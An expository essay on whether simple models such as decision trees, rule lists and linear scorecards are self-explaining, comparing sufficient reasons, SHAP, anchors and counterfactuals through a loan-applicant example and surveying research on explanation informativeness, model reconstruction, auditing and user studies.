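Suppose another lender refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, a missed payment or a low income, and its decision tree tests for these in that order. For an applicant whose only problem is a low income, the path to the refusal is "no bankruptcy, no missed payment, low income". But the low income is enough by itself, because this lender refuses everyone with a low income. The first two conditions are true of the applicant but did not contribute to the refusal.

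With n conditions instead of three, the path has n tests, though a single condition is still enough to explain the decision. This happens whatever the order of the tests. At each step, the lender refuses the applicants who meet the condition, and everyone else faces the same rule with one condition fewer, so someone who meets only the last condition has to go through every test. Izza and colleagues use this argument to prove that every tree that represents such a rule exactly, even the smallest, has a path with n tests for a decision that one fact settles.

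A path can also leave out reasons. An applicant with a bankruptcy, a missed payment and a low income leaves the tree after the first test, so the path contains only the bankruptcy. Either of the other two problems would also have been enough for a refusal, so this lender would refuse the applicant again after the bankruptcy was cleared from the record. Izza and colleagues deliberately consider only features on the path, because they want an explanation that holds for every case that follows it. That is sensible for describing the tree, but it doesn't help this applicant.

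These problems come from the tree, not from the rule it represents. If the lender wrote the same rule as an unordered list of disqualifying conditions, anyone could see that a low income was enough to disqualify an applicant. Rudin's example of a lender with several hundred conditions has this form.

Ordered rule lists are less helpful, because the rule that applies to a person may not give the shortest reason for the prediction. In the arrest list that Rudin discusses, a 19-year-old man with five prior offences falls under the first rule, which predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20. That rule uses two facts about him, his age and sex. His prior offences alone would have led to the same prediction, because a later rule predicts arrest for anyone with more than three.

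The conditions of a rule can even be insufficient to guarantee its label. Marques-Silva describes a list of rules in which the second rule applies to an instance because of three of its feature values. Those values don't guarantee the label, because changing other features could make the first rule apply, which gives the opposite label. One sufficient reason for the decision omits a feature that the second rule mentions and includes one that it doesn't. Marques-Silva mistakenly calls the omitted feature irrelevant, though it belongs to another sufficient reason for the same decision.

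### How often paths are redundant

Izza and colleagues looked for redundant paths in decision trees trained on 67 public datasets. They counted a path as redundant if it tested at least one feature that wasn't needed to guarantee the prediction. They built the trees with two programs: Interpretable AI, which aims to produce readable trees and which they limited to a depth of six, and ITI, whose trees were deeper on average. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in the trees from Interpretable AI and 46.9% in those from ITI.

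On average, the redundant paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of the possible inputs. Every combination of feature values counts equally in these figures, so they don't measure how many real people would follow a redundant path.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets, as these results for Interpretable AI show:

| Dataset | Paths in the tree | Redundant paths | Unneeded features on redundant paths, on average |
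|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 22 | 86% | 45% |
| Lending | 23 | 73% | 25% |
| Adult | 42 | 33% | 25% |
| COMPAS | 39 | 17% | 17% |
| Letter | 64 | 1% | 20% |
| Pendigits | 61 | 0% | none |

Paths in these trees have at most six tests, so a quarter of a path is one test or slightly more. Redundancy was common in shallow trees, but it usually amounted to one or two features.

The gap between the length of a path and the size of its sufficient reasons was much greater in deep trees. On a dataset about thyroid disease, ITI produced a path with 40 tests whose sufficient reasons had only five or six features. Part of that difference may arise because ITI's trees often test the same feature repeatedly. On another dataset, a path with ten tests had 39 different sufficient reasons, each with two to four features, so anyone replacing the path with a minimal reason would have to choose among them.

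Izza and colleagues also checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications going back decades. All 24 had at least one redundant path, although many were so small that this meant one path out of three or four.

The results for optimal sparse trees matter most for Rudin's view, because her algorithms also penalise size during training. Izza and colleagues examined six published trees from such algorithms, with five to nine paths each. Between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant in each of five trees, and 28% were redundant in the sixth. They overlook the sixth tree when they give the range for all six as 55% to 75%.

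One of the six trees, for noughts and crosses, has a path that tests whether x holds the centre and each of the four corners, but holding the two right-hand corners is enough to determine the label. Another tree predicts rearrest with much the same tests as the tree that Rudin and Carlson show. For a 20-year-old with two prior crimes and no juvenile record, it checks for a juvenile record before predicting rearrest. It would make the same prediction if the person had a juvenile record, so age and prior crimes are enough to determine the prediction.

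Optimisation doesn't prevent redundancy because it penalises the size of the whole tree, not the number of facts that each decision needs. Izza and colleagues prove that a tree is free of redundancy only if the conditions on every path form a minimal reason for the decision. They argue that very few functions can be written as such a tree, so redundancy is nearly unavoidable in practice. The tree for pendigits, a dataset of handwritten digits, is an exception even though it isn't tiny.

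### How hard it is to find a reason

A simple procedure finds one sufficient reason. It starts with all the instance's values and removes each in turn, restoring a value only if the remaining values no longer determine the label. One pass is enough, because a value that was needed alongside many others is still needed after some of those others are removed.

For Ben, trying to remove income first, then history and then missed payments leaves history and missed payments. The reverse order leaves income and history. So the reason an applicant receives can depend on the order in which a programmer happens to list the features.

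Each check in a tree is a search for a path to another label that the fixed values don't rule out. Izza and colleagues report that removing the redundancy from Interpretable AI's trees took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with 70 seconds to train one.

The result is subset-minimal, which means that removing any feature would leave an insufficient reason. A different reason may be smaller. For the 19-year-old man with five prior offences, age and sex form a subset-minimal reason because neither is enough without the other, but the smallest reason is his prior offences alone.

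Finding the smallest reason can be much harder. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, propose comparing kinds of model by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about their decisions. For models with yes-or-no features, they found:

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that certain values fix the label | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
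| Find the smallest sufficient reason | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find the fewest features whose change alters the label | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Count how many inputs with certain values get a label | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |

"Fast" means the time needed grows moderately with the model's size. None of the other entries has a known method that is fast in every case. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete counting problems are harder still.

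The smallest reason for a decision is the smallest set of feature values that guarantees it. This set is easy to find for a linear model because the points each feature can add don't depend on the other features. For a refused applicant, a program can rank the features by how many points they could add, let them vary starting with the lowest, and stop just before their total reaches the shortfall. In a tree, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, so there is no such ranking.

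Linear models and trees are therefore both easier to explain than neural networks by this measure, except that counting is as hard for linear models as for networks. Between linear models and trees, neither is easier overall. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the comparison to statements such as "even if Ana had earned $20,000 more, the lender would have refused her", which describe changes that leave the label the same. Computing these statements is also fast for linear models and tree-like diagrams but NP-complete for neural networks.

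A global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values fix the label for every instance, so it contains every feature that any decision depends on. For the scorecard it must contain all three features, because Ana's refusal depends on all of them. Bassan and colleagues found that finding the smallest such set is fast for a tree but coNP-complete for a linear model. This reverses the order for single decisions, where the smallest sufficient reason is easier to find for a linear model than for a tree.

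The formula of a linear model shows which features it contains, but not always which ones its decisions depend on, because a feature can have a weight and still never affect a decision. Suppose the lender adds half a point for having a landline, and records income in whole tens of thousands and credit history in whole years. Every score without the half point is then a whole number, so the half point can never lift anyone from below 15 to the pass mark. This is easy to see with these weights, but with dozens of unequal weights, someone might have to search a vast number of combinations to find out whether a small term ever matters.

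### Whether anchors and attributions already supply the reason

An anchor resembles a sufficient reason but can have exceptions. Marques-Silva reports that researchers used logic to check anchors for boosted trees, which combine many small trees. They counted an anchor as incorrect if any possible input matched the anchor's feature values but got a different label. By this test, 3.0% of anchors were incorrect on the lending dataset, 80.5% on the adult dataset and 99.7% on a dataset of German credit applicants.

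The test is strict, because an anchor with 95% precision has exceptions by definition and many of the counterexamples may never occur. Marques-Silva acknowledges the second point and cites later work with less negative results. But Ribeiro and colleagues informally described anchors as rules under which changes to the other features "do not matter", and that description is wrong for most anchors on two of these three datasets.

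He also gives an example against SHAP. A model with four yes-or-no features outputs 1 only if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly two of the first three are. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0. The first three values guarantee this output, and the fourth feature appears in no sufficient reason. Yet SHAP gives the largest attribution, 0.17, to the fourth feature, the only unneeded one, and −0.12 to each of the others.

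The numbers are correct as averages. Setting the fourth feature to 1 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, and SHAP assigns it a positive attribution. The example shows that a list of attributions ordered by size is not necessarily a list of the facts that settled a decision.

### Replies on behalf of simple models

As Marques-Silva concedes, a redundant path is still correct because everyone who meets all its conditions gets the same label. He answers that if redundancy were acceptable, a list of all the features would be an acceptable explanation too. That doesn't follow, since a path with one unneeded test is much closer to a minimal reason than a file with 58 features. His better argument is that people can relate only a few concepts at once, and unneeded conditions use up some of that capacity. Izza and colleagues give the example of a physician who is distracted from the symptoms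 that matter for a diagnosis.

Redundancy can also lead to a false conclusion. An applicant who is given the path "no bankruptcy, no missed payment, low income" could infer that the lender objects to low incomes only in that combination. The path alone doesn't show whether this is true, so the applicant would need the rest of the tree to find out.

Marques-Silva adds that some trees in practical use are large and deep. This barely weakens Rudin's view, because she wouldn't call such trees interpretable and Lipton's objection about size already applies to them.

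A second reply is that minimal reasons are quick to compute from a tree, so redundancy justifies adding a small program to a simple model, not giving up the model. Izza and colleagues largely agree, concluding that trees are justifiably called interpretable because people can compute rigorous explanations for them efficiently. For a neural network, even checking a proposed reason is coNP-complete. Marques-Silva warns in his later survey that problems that are hard in the worst case are often manageable in practice, but he says scale is still a difficulty for some models, including neural networks.

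This reply creates a problem for defenders of simple models. According to Marques-Silva, practical methods for computing minimal reasons for a model's decisions also exist for random forests and boosted trees, which hardly anyone could read. If a model counts as interpretable because a program can compute such reasons, then some unreadable models count too.

The third reply is that brevity is only one meaning of interpretability. Izza and colleagues conclude that trees are not interpretable as long as interpretability means having succinct explanations. Simulatability requires just that a person can work out the model's output by hand. Someone who follows three tests to the right label has done that, even if some of the tests were unneeded. Barceló and colleagues likewise say they don't claim to have found the right notion of interpretability. Their measure is limited, since it rates a linear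 model with a thousand features as easy to explain even if the smallest reason for a decision contains 400 values.

### What is left of the original claim

Lundberg and Lee's claim about simple models holds up well in Ana's case. Her only sufficient reason is her complete file, so no shorter list of her values could guarantee the refusal. The formula shows how her three values combine.

This view is weaker in Ben's case. He can work out all three of his reasons exactly from the formula, his file and the feature ranges, without a second model, so in that sense the scorecard contains the explanation. But he has to do that calculation himself, and it takes more than reading the formula and checking his score. For all but a short tree or rule list, most people would need a program to do it.

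The calculation also supports two true and equally short explanations of Ben's refusal, and the model provides no basis for choosing between them. If the lender tells Ben that his income and credit history were enough for a refusal, he can infer that paying on time would not have changed the decision. If it tells him that his income and missed payments were enough, he can infer that a longer credit history would not have changed it.

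## What each kind of explanation reveals about the model

One way to compare kinds of explanation, as with Ben's three reasons, is to ask what someone without the model could infer about it from each. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) expressed this question mathematically in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They found that readers can infer nothing about the model from many popular methods unless they already know that it is simple or well behaved.

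### How much an explanation rules out

Suppose the lender keeps the scorecard secret, and Ana knows only her file and her score of 10. Many models would give her that score. Günther and colleagues describe her position with three sets of models:

- F contains every model that Ana considers possible at the start.
- F_predict contains the models in F that give her a score of 10.
- F_explain contains the models in F_predict for which the explanation she received would also be correct.

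If F_explain is the same as F_predict, the explanation is trivial. For example, "Your score is 10 because the model's output for you is 10" is perfectly faithful to the model but explains nothing. Anything someone could work out from Ana's data without running the model, such as which of her feature values is the largest, is also trivial.

An explanation can also rule out some models without telling Ana anything useful. A decision tree's output is constant within each of its regions, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If the lender used a tree and told Ana that the gradient at her file was zero, she could rule out only the trees with a boundary exactly through her file. The remaining trees could treat other applicants in almost any way. Günther and colleagues therefore compare the complexity of the two sets instead of only checking whether one is smaller.

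Their measure is Rademacher complexity, which learning theorists use to describe how well a set of models can fit pure noise. Draw n random inputs x₁, …, xₙ and flip a coin for each, recording σᵢ as +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the model in the set whose outputs agree best with the coin flips. The complexity is the average result over all such draws:

Rₙ(F) = average of [the largest value, over all f in F, of (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) / n]

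A set with only one model has a complexity of 0, because its agreements and disagreements with the coins cancel out on average. If outputs range from −1 to 1 and the set contains a perfect match for every pattern of flips, the complexity is 1. An explanation is informative if

Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict),

which means that the models Ana still has to consider are less able to fit noise than before.

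The result depends heavily on F. Although the paper's title refers to simple functions, its theorems are about what the reader knows. The scorecard is as simple as a model can be, but an explanation of it can be informative only to someone who knows that it is linear.

### Gradients

If Ana knows that the model is linear, she can read its weights from the gradient at her file. Her score then determines the constant term, so only one model is possible and the complexity falls to zero.

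Now suppose she knows only that the model is differentiable and always within 0.01 points of some linear formula. The lender could be using

score = 2 × income + history − 6 × missed + 0.01 × sin(1000 × income).

This model gives nearly everyone the same label as the scorecard, but its slope for income is 2 + 10 × cos(1000 × income), so a change of about $31 in income can move the slope from 12 to −8. The gradient at Ana's file therefore depends mostly on where her income happens to fall in the cosine's cycle.

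Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative in this case. Their proof starts with the model in F_predict that best fits any given set of random inputs and coin flips. Changing this model only in a tiny area around Ana can give it the required gradient there. The area can be small enough to contain none of the random inputs, so the changed model fits the flips just as well. The same argument works if Ana knows only that the model is differentiable, or only that it is a polynomial.

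Gradients become informative again if she knows a limit on how steep the model is and another on how quickly its slope changes, because the gradient at her file must then hold approximately for some distance around it. A limit on steepness alone isn't enough, since the model could still have a different slope in a tiny area around her file. Instead of a limit on how quickly the slope changes, the lender can state how much the gradient varies within a given distance of her file.

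The ripple example is less of a problem for LIME, which Günther and colleagues treat as an approximate gradient. A surrogate fitted over a neighbourhood much wider than $31 would average out the ripple.

### Counterfactuals and anchors

The results for counterfactuals depend on whether Ana knows that the point she receives is the nearest one with a different label. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual strong if it is guaranteed to be the nearest such point, and weak if it can be any input with a different label.

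Suppose Ana learns that an applicant with (5, 6, 0) passes, but knows only that the model is continuous, or only that it is a decision tree of unknown depth. This weak counterfactual is uninformative because a model flexible enough to fit any set of coin flips can fit them and also pass one more applicant.

If the model is a shallow tree, fitting that applicant leaves less room to fit others. A tree of depth two has at most four endpoints. Ana takes up one and the passing applicant another, which leaves at most two for fitting the coin flips. A Lipschitz bound instead limits how steeply the score can change. For the scorecard, the limit is √41, or about 6.4 points, per unit of distance. If Ana knows this limit and learns that the applicant with (5, 6, 0) scored 16, one point above the pass mark, she can infer that everyone within about 0.16 units of that applicant passes too. She needs the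 score as well as the label, because an applicant exactly at the pass mark could have refused applicants arbitrarily close by.

A strong counterfactual is informative whether or not Ana knows any such limit. If the nearest boundary point is 0.78 units away, the lender refuses everyone closer to her than that, however complicated the model is. Perfect anchors, which have no exceptions, are informative in the same way because they fix the label for a whole block of applicants. Both results contradict a literal reading of the paper's title. Günther and colleagues answer that practical counterfactual algorithms never guarantee finding the nearest point. That is true of the usual heuristic searches, but the solvers that Barceló and colleagues applied to nearest-neighbour classifiers do find it.

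Anchors with exceptions are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. Suppose a rule covers Ana with 96% precision. A deep enough tree can assign any labels to a finite number of random applicants under the rule, using regions so small that they barely affect the precision. It can then place exceptions elsewhere under the rule to make up the remaining 4%. For trees of limited depth, Günther and colleagues prove that such an anchor is informative if n is large enough, because the tree then has too few endpoints to allow every labeling.

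The result for deep trees shows a weakness in the definition. Someone who knows that the lender refuses 96% of the applicants covered by a rule can predict "refuse" for the next such applicant and be right 96% of the time. That is surely knowledge about the model, but the definition doesn't count it, because it depends on whether some model in the set could fit any given coin flips, not on how often a prediction would be right. So Günther and colleagues go too far when they write that "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from such explanations unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability.

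### SHAP and the limits of attributions

SHAP values depend on the model's output over much of the input space, so changing the model only near Ana isn't enough to set them to arbitrary values. Her attributions of −2, −6 and −3 add up to −11, so anyone who knows her score of 10 can infer that the average score is 21. In a small enough class of models, this average restricts which models are possible. A shallow tree that uses all its endpoints to fit random inputs has little freedom left to match the average. Günther and colleagues use this to prove that SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth when n is large enough.

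A tree of unlimited depth can match the coin flips in tiny regions around the random applicants and still have the right average and the right SHAP values for Ana. Apart from the average, her SHAP values depend only on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with her. If the features vary continuously, random applicants almost never share one.

The same is true for generalized additive models if each feature's curve can be a tree of any depth. This is more surprising, because SHAP is exact for additive models. Each attribution equals the height of the feature's curve at Ana's value minus the curve's average height. But this describes only one point on each curve, whereas someone who has the model, as Rudin recommends, can see the whole curve.

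Suppose a second lender uses the same scorecard, except that it replaces 2 × income with 20 − 2 × income for incomes between $45,000 and $55,000. Ana earns $50,000, so both lenders give her 10 points for income. If applicants' incomes are evenly spread within this band, the average there is also 10 points for both lenders, and her SHAP values are identical. But $2,000 more income would raise her income points to 10.4 with the first lender and lower them to 9.6 with the second, a difference the SHAP values don't show.

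This problem also occurs outside invented examples. Günther and colleagues cite Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), who show that feature attributions often fail to test properties of a model in general settings. An attribution for a linear model does show which way the score will move, but only because the weight is the same everywhere.

### What a reader could recover from Ana's case

The table below shows what two people could learn about the secret scorecard from different explanations of Ana's refusal. Both know her file, her label and the pass mark of 15, but only one knows that the model is linear.

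| What they receive | What someone learns who knows that the model is linear | What someone learns who knows nothing about its form |
|---|---|---|
| The label alone | Ana is on the refusing side of some plane | Only her label |
| Her score of 10 and the gradient (2, 1, −6) | The whole formula | How the score responds to vanishingly small changes in her file |
| Her score, the SHAP values (−2, −6, −3) and the average applicant (6, 12, 0.5) | The whole formula | The average score, 21, and restrictions on some other averages |
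| The nearest boundary point, (5.24, 6.12, 0.27) | The whole boundary, but not the scores | The lender refuses everyone within 0.78 units of her |
| An anchor without exceptions: income at most $50,000, history under 11 years, at least one missed payment | The lender refuses everyone who meets these conditions | The same |
| A similar refused applicant, (5, 7, 1) | The lender also refuses everyone on the straight line between the two | That applicant's label |
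| A passing applicant, (5, 6, 0) | Missed payments lower the score | That applicant's label |

A reader can recover each feature's weight by dividing its SHAP value by the difference between Ana's value for that feature and the average. This gives −2/(5 − 6) = 2 for income, −6/(6 − 12) = 1 for history and −3/(1 − 0.5) = −6 for missed payments. The method would fail for any feature on which Ana was exactly average. If her income were $60,000, its SHAP value would be zero whatever its weight, and the reader would need another applicant's explanation to find the weight.

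The nearest boundary point determines every applicant's label but not their score. If the lender doubled everyone's distance from the pass mark, so that Ana scored 5 and the average applicant scored 27, the boundary would not move.

Knowing that the model is linear doesn't change what the anchor reveals. A flat boundary could still pass between the block of applicants it covers and any applicant outside, so any applicant outside could have either label. The anchor is much less informative than a gradient to someone who knows that the model is linear, but more dependable for someone who doesn't.

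In most rows, then, Ana learns more from being told that the model is linear than from the explanation that accompanies that statement. The lender has to supply this information, which is easy if it is true. If the model is a deep network, the lender can't honestly say it is linear, and Ana can infer much less from the same kinds of explanation.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Other researchers have found that explanations reveal too much. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, were concerned that a company may reveal its model by explaining the model's outputs. A company may want to keep the model secret because it is commercially valuable, because people could game it, or because it could leak information about the people in its training data.

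The first row of weights in the table is their simplest case, since one gradient reveals every weight of a linear model. A single score reveals less, so recovering the scorecard's three weights and constant term from scores alone would require the scores of four applicants whose files don't all lie in one plane.

Their main theorem is about a neural network with one layer of h hidden units:

f(x) = w₁ × max(A₁·x, 0) + … + w_h × max(A_h·x, 0)

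Here Aᵢ·x is a weighted sum of the features. Each unit contributes nothing on one side of a plane and a linear amount on the other. The gradient is therefore constant within each region between the planes and jumps wherever a plane is crossed. The reconstruction uses these jumps:

1. Choose a random line through the input space.
2. Ask for gradients along the line, repeatedly halving the interval, until two very close points have different gradients.
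3. Subtract one gradient from the other. With high probability only one plane lies between the points, so the difference is wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ for one hidden unit.
4. Continue along the line until all h units have been found.
5. Work out the missing signs from the network's outputs at 2h further points, by solving a set of linear equations.

The network f(x) = 3 × max(x₁, 0) − 2 × max(x₂, 0) has two features and two hidden units. Its gradient is (3, −2) at (1, 1) and (3, 0) at (1, −1). Halving the interval between these points shows that the gradient jumps at x₂ = 0. The two gradients differ by (0, −2), which contains the second unit's weights. This difference doesn't show on which side of x₂ = 0 the unit is active, so the last step is necessary.

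The number of queries grows as h log h and doesn't depend on the number of features. This is close to the minimum, because with d features the network has dh + h parameters and each gradient supplies only about d numbers, so no method could work with far fewer than h gradients. Someone with access only to outputs would need roughly d times as many queries. The theorem assumes that the directions A₁, …, A_h are linearly independent, which excludes any network with more hidden units than features.

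In experiments on the standard image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method, training a new network to match the gradients they had collected. This took orders of magnitude fewer queries than training on outputs, even when they assumed the attacker didn't know the original network's design or the distribution of its data.

Counterfactuals reveal the boundary in a similar way. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) prove in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* that the line from an instance to its nearest counterfactual is perpendicular to the boundary, even a curved one, provided it is smooth. The largest sphere centered on the instance that doesn't cross the boundary touches it at the counterfactual. The sphere and the boundary therefore share a tangent plane at that point, and this plane is perpendicular to the sphere's radius. Each nearest counterfactual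 thus reveals a plane that approximates the boundary nearby.

If the passing applicants form a convex region (one without dents or holes), the flat pieces enclose it and fit it more tightly as their number grows. For a smooth boundary and evenly spread inputs, the average share of inputs that the copy mislabels falls roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)), where n is the number of counterfactuals and d is the number of features. Halving the error takes twice as many counterfactuals with three features and about a thousand times as many with 21.

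Dissanayake and Dutta also propose a practical attack that needs counterfactuals to be near the boundary, but not necessarily the nearest ones. An earlier method trained the copy on counterfactuals as ordinary passing applicants. Training tends to keep a boundary away from the examples, so the copied boundary ended up in the wrong place, especially when the lender explained only refusals. The new attack treats counterfactuals differently from other examples during training, and on four real datasets its copies agreed with the original model more often than the earlier method's did. Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that copying a model can also help applicants, who could pool their explanations to estimate their chances before they apply. This would help people whose credit scores fall with each application.

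### Why these results don't conflict

Gradients can reveal a whole network but convey nothing about a differentiable function, which seems contradictory. The number of explanations can't be the whole reason. A reconstruction uses many and Günther and colleagues consider a single one, but they point out that their negative results extend to any number. Someone could alter a flexible model in tiny areas around a thousand applicants as easily as around one. If the lender's model had the ripple described above, and applicants knew only that it was roughly linear, a thousand gradients would describe the ripple at a thousand places.

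The more important difference is what the reader assumes about the model. Milli and colleagues' method works because the network can bend only along h planes, so a few jumps account for everything it does. More queries then help because each one settles part of a limited list of unknowns. Dissanayake and Dutta's theorem assumes a smooth, convex boundary and uses nearest counterfactuals, which Günther and colleagues agree are informative about any model.

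Even in the experiments where the attacker didn't know the network's design, the attacker had to choose a network to train, and that choice built in assumptions about how a plausible model behaves between the points where its gradient is known. The copies presumably did well because the original networks behaved in similar ways. Their success is good evidence about networks trained on those two sets of images, but it isn't a guarantee for models in general.

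So a lender shouldn't rely on the negative theorems to protect its model. They allow for models with arbitrarily fine ripples, which few lenders would use on purpose. But Ana can't rely on the reconstructions either, because she doesn't know whether her lender's model is well-behaved.

### Checking whether explanations are true

So far, we have assumed that the lender computes every explanation honestly. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) drop that assumption in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. They study audits in which an outside auditor or a group of users pools the model's decisions and explanations and looks for contradictions, and they prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries such an audit needs.

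Suppose the lender gives Ana a local explanation by telling her that it refuses everyone in a certain region around her. An auditor can catch a false claim only by finding someone in the region who was approved, so the pooled cases must include other people in that region. If applicants are evenly spread and the region covers half the range of each feature, it contains an eighth of them when there are three features, but only about one in a million when there are 20. An auditor who can't choose the inputs would then need an enormous number of cases to find even one that tests the claim.

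An audit is much easier if the lender commits to a simple type of model. A linear model has the same gradient for every applicant, so if two applicants compare their explanations and find different gradients, either the model isn't linear or at least one explanation is false. If the lender says only that its model is differentiable, both gradients could be correct.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which counterfactual explanations show one sex passing only with an income above $50,000 and the other only with an income of $50,000 or less. A linear model can't produce this pattern, because income would have to raise the score for one sex and lower it for the other. An auditor who collected such explanations would know that they didn't come from the linear model the provider claimed to use. A dishonest provider could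 still pass this check by choosing false or selective explanations that fit some linear model.

### Whether information makes an explanation useful

Günther and colleagues hold that an explanation must be informative to be useful, because no presentation can make up for missing information. The case of the clerical error shows that this is too strict. If Ana's missed payment was a mistake, she needs to know only whether the corrected file, (5, 6, 0), would pass. The lender can give her an exact answer, which is useful to her even though it is a weak counterfactual and therefore uninformative by their definition if she knows nothing about the model's form.

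This is partly because the theorem assumes that features vary continuously, so any particular file has probability zero and its label doesn't affect the complexity. But real files often contain whole numbers. If the lender recorded every feature in whole units, some applicants would have exactly the file (5, 6, 0), and learning that they pass would reduce the complexity a little.

The condition is more convincing when a person needs time to act on the explanation. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account learns that a balance of $14,000 would get her the loan. She plans to earn $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so she will be 34 when she applies again. But the counterfactual describes someone who is still 32 and earns $50,000. Her plan works only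 if the model still approves her when her age and income change and when her balance goes above $14,000. A single counterfactual point doesn't guarantee either, and with a random forest both can fail.

The paper's remedy is to tell the applicant the region in which the advice remains valid. In its worked example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses someone without savings, and the suggested change is to save 100 marks. The accompanying card adds that any larger amount also works, as long as the person doesn't open a checking account. It also says that housing makes no difference but a change of job might. These statements describe a block of possible applicants, which makes the explanation more practical and also informative in the mathematical sense.

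The card can also show whether similar applicants would get the same advice, since they do not always. In the earlier curved example, with a score of 4 − x₁² − x₂, an instance at (0, 0) has two equally near boundary points, one on each side. The shortest way across the boundary therefore involves raising x₁ for someone whose x₁ is slightly above zero, and lowering it for someone whose x₁ is slightly below.

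The definition doesn't measure how much an informative explanation conveys. A perfect anchor that covers one applicant in a million counts as informative, although hardly anyone could use it. Günther and colleagues recognise this problem. If β limits how quickly a model's slope can change, then β = 0 means that the model is linear and one gradient reveals it completely. As β grows, the gradient conveys less, but it stays informative for every finite β. They leave open which values of β still allow practically useful explanations.

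The measure also doesn't show whether a simple model is its own best explanation. If the lender hands over the model, F_explain contains only that model, so the complexity is zero whether or not the model is simple. The scorecard's advantage is that people can use what it contains, but Günther and colleagues deliberately leave the human reader out of their analysis.

The opposite problem arises for someone who already has the scorecard. F then contains only one model, so every further explanation is trivial. The definition assumes that readers have already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know, so Ben would learn nothing from hearing that his income and credit history were enough for a refusal, although he might never have worked that out.

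Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reach a similar result in a different way. They value an explanation by how much it improves decisions, such as a doctor's decision to order a biopsy. If a program computes the explanation from the patient's data and the model's prediction, a doctor who already made perfect use of both would gain nothing from it. Any benefit must therefore come from helping people use information they already have. This doesn't apply to Ana while the model is secret, because her question is about the model, and her file and label don't determine how it classifies other files.

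The researchers tested the approach on hospital records and chest X-rays. They scored each decision 1 for a biopsy that found the disease, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy and 0.5 for no biopsy. Perfect use of the patients' data would have raised the average score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, compared with treating every patient alike. They then measured how much of this gain someone could get from an explanation without seeing the data. Similar cases and counterfactual cases provided more of the gain than LIME or SHAP, but all four provided far less than the data.

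## What people can do with each kind of explanation

Real readers get tired, slip up in arithmetic and miss conclusions that follow from what they know, so only experiments can show whether simple models are as easy to understand as Lundberg and Lee claim. Researchers give people a model or an explanation and then a task. Most of the experiments below use one of four tasks:

- In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. Someone with the scorecard and Ana's file should answer "refuse".
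- In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, and predicts the output for a changed input. For Ana's file without the missed payment, the right answer is "pass".
- In error detection, the person has to notice that an output is wrong about the world. An applicant with an income of $80,000 and no credit history scores 16 and passes, partly because someone who has never borrowed can't have missed a payment. A loan officer ought to hesitate over that case.
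- In a fairness judgment, the person decides whether the model treated someone acceptably. This task has no correct answer unless the researchers set a standard, such as that a change of race alone must not change the label.

Experimenters use "simulatability" more loosely than Lipton does. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as how well people can predict a model's outputs given its explanations, whether or not they work anything out by hand.

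### Visible and hidden linear models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the claim for linear models in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 crowd workers. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, with all eight features listed, and the same predictions for the ordinary ones, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

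In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then guessed what the model would predict for others. The closest guesses came from people who could see the two-feature model, which adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant. The reported test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than that of the other three groups.

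People who could see all eight weights of the eight-feature model were the worst at predicting the model's output, worse even than people who saw no weights. Their average error was about 0.6 standard deviations larger than everyone else's. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it came out the same way in a second experiment with prices cut to a tenth.

So the results support Lundberg and Lee for a formula with two terms but count against them for one with eight, which is still a simple model by most standards. Most people can't add up eight products in their heads, and participants who couldn't see the model may have done better by relying on the practice examples. The eight-feature model also had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, to correct for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and Lipton warns that this kind of weight can mislead readers. The scorecard has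 three terms and small whole-number weights, so it is probably closer to the two-term formula.

In a survey reported in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021), people also rated a linear model with 14 features as harder to understand than a model with six visible contributions and an unexplained remainder of 10%. But the differences were small, and nobody checked what the raters had understood.

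Understanding the two-feature model didn't lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions. People who saw the two-feature model departed from its predictions about as much as people given the hidden eight-feature model departed from theirs (p = 0.5), even though the first group reported slightly more confidence in their model in the first experiment (0.25 points higher on a five-point scale).

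Closeness to a prediction is an imperfect measure of reliance, since a person may have had the same figure in mind already. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) makes this point about agreement with AI advice in general. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore asked for an estimate before participants saw the model, and computed

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

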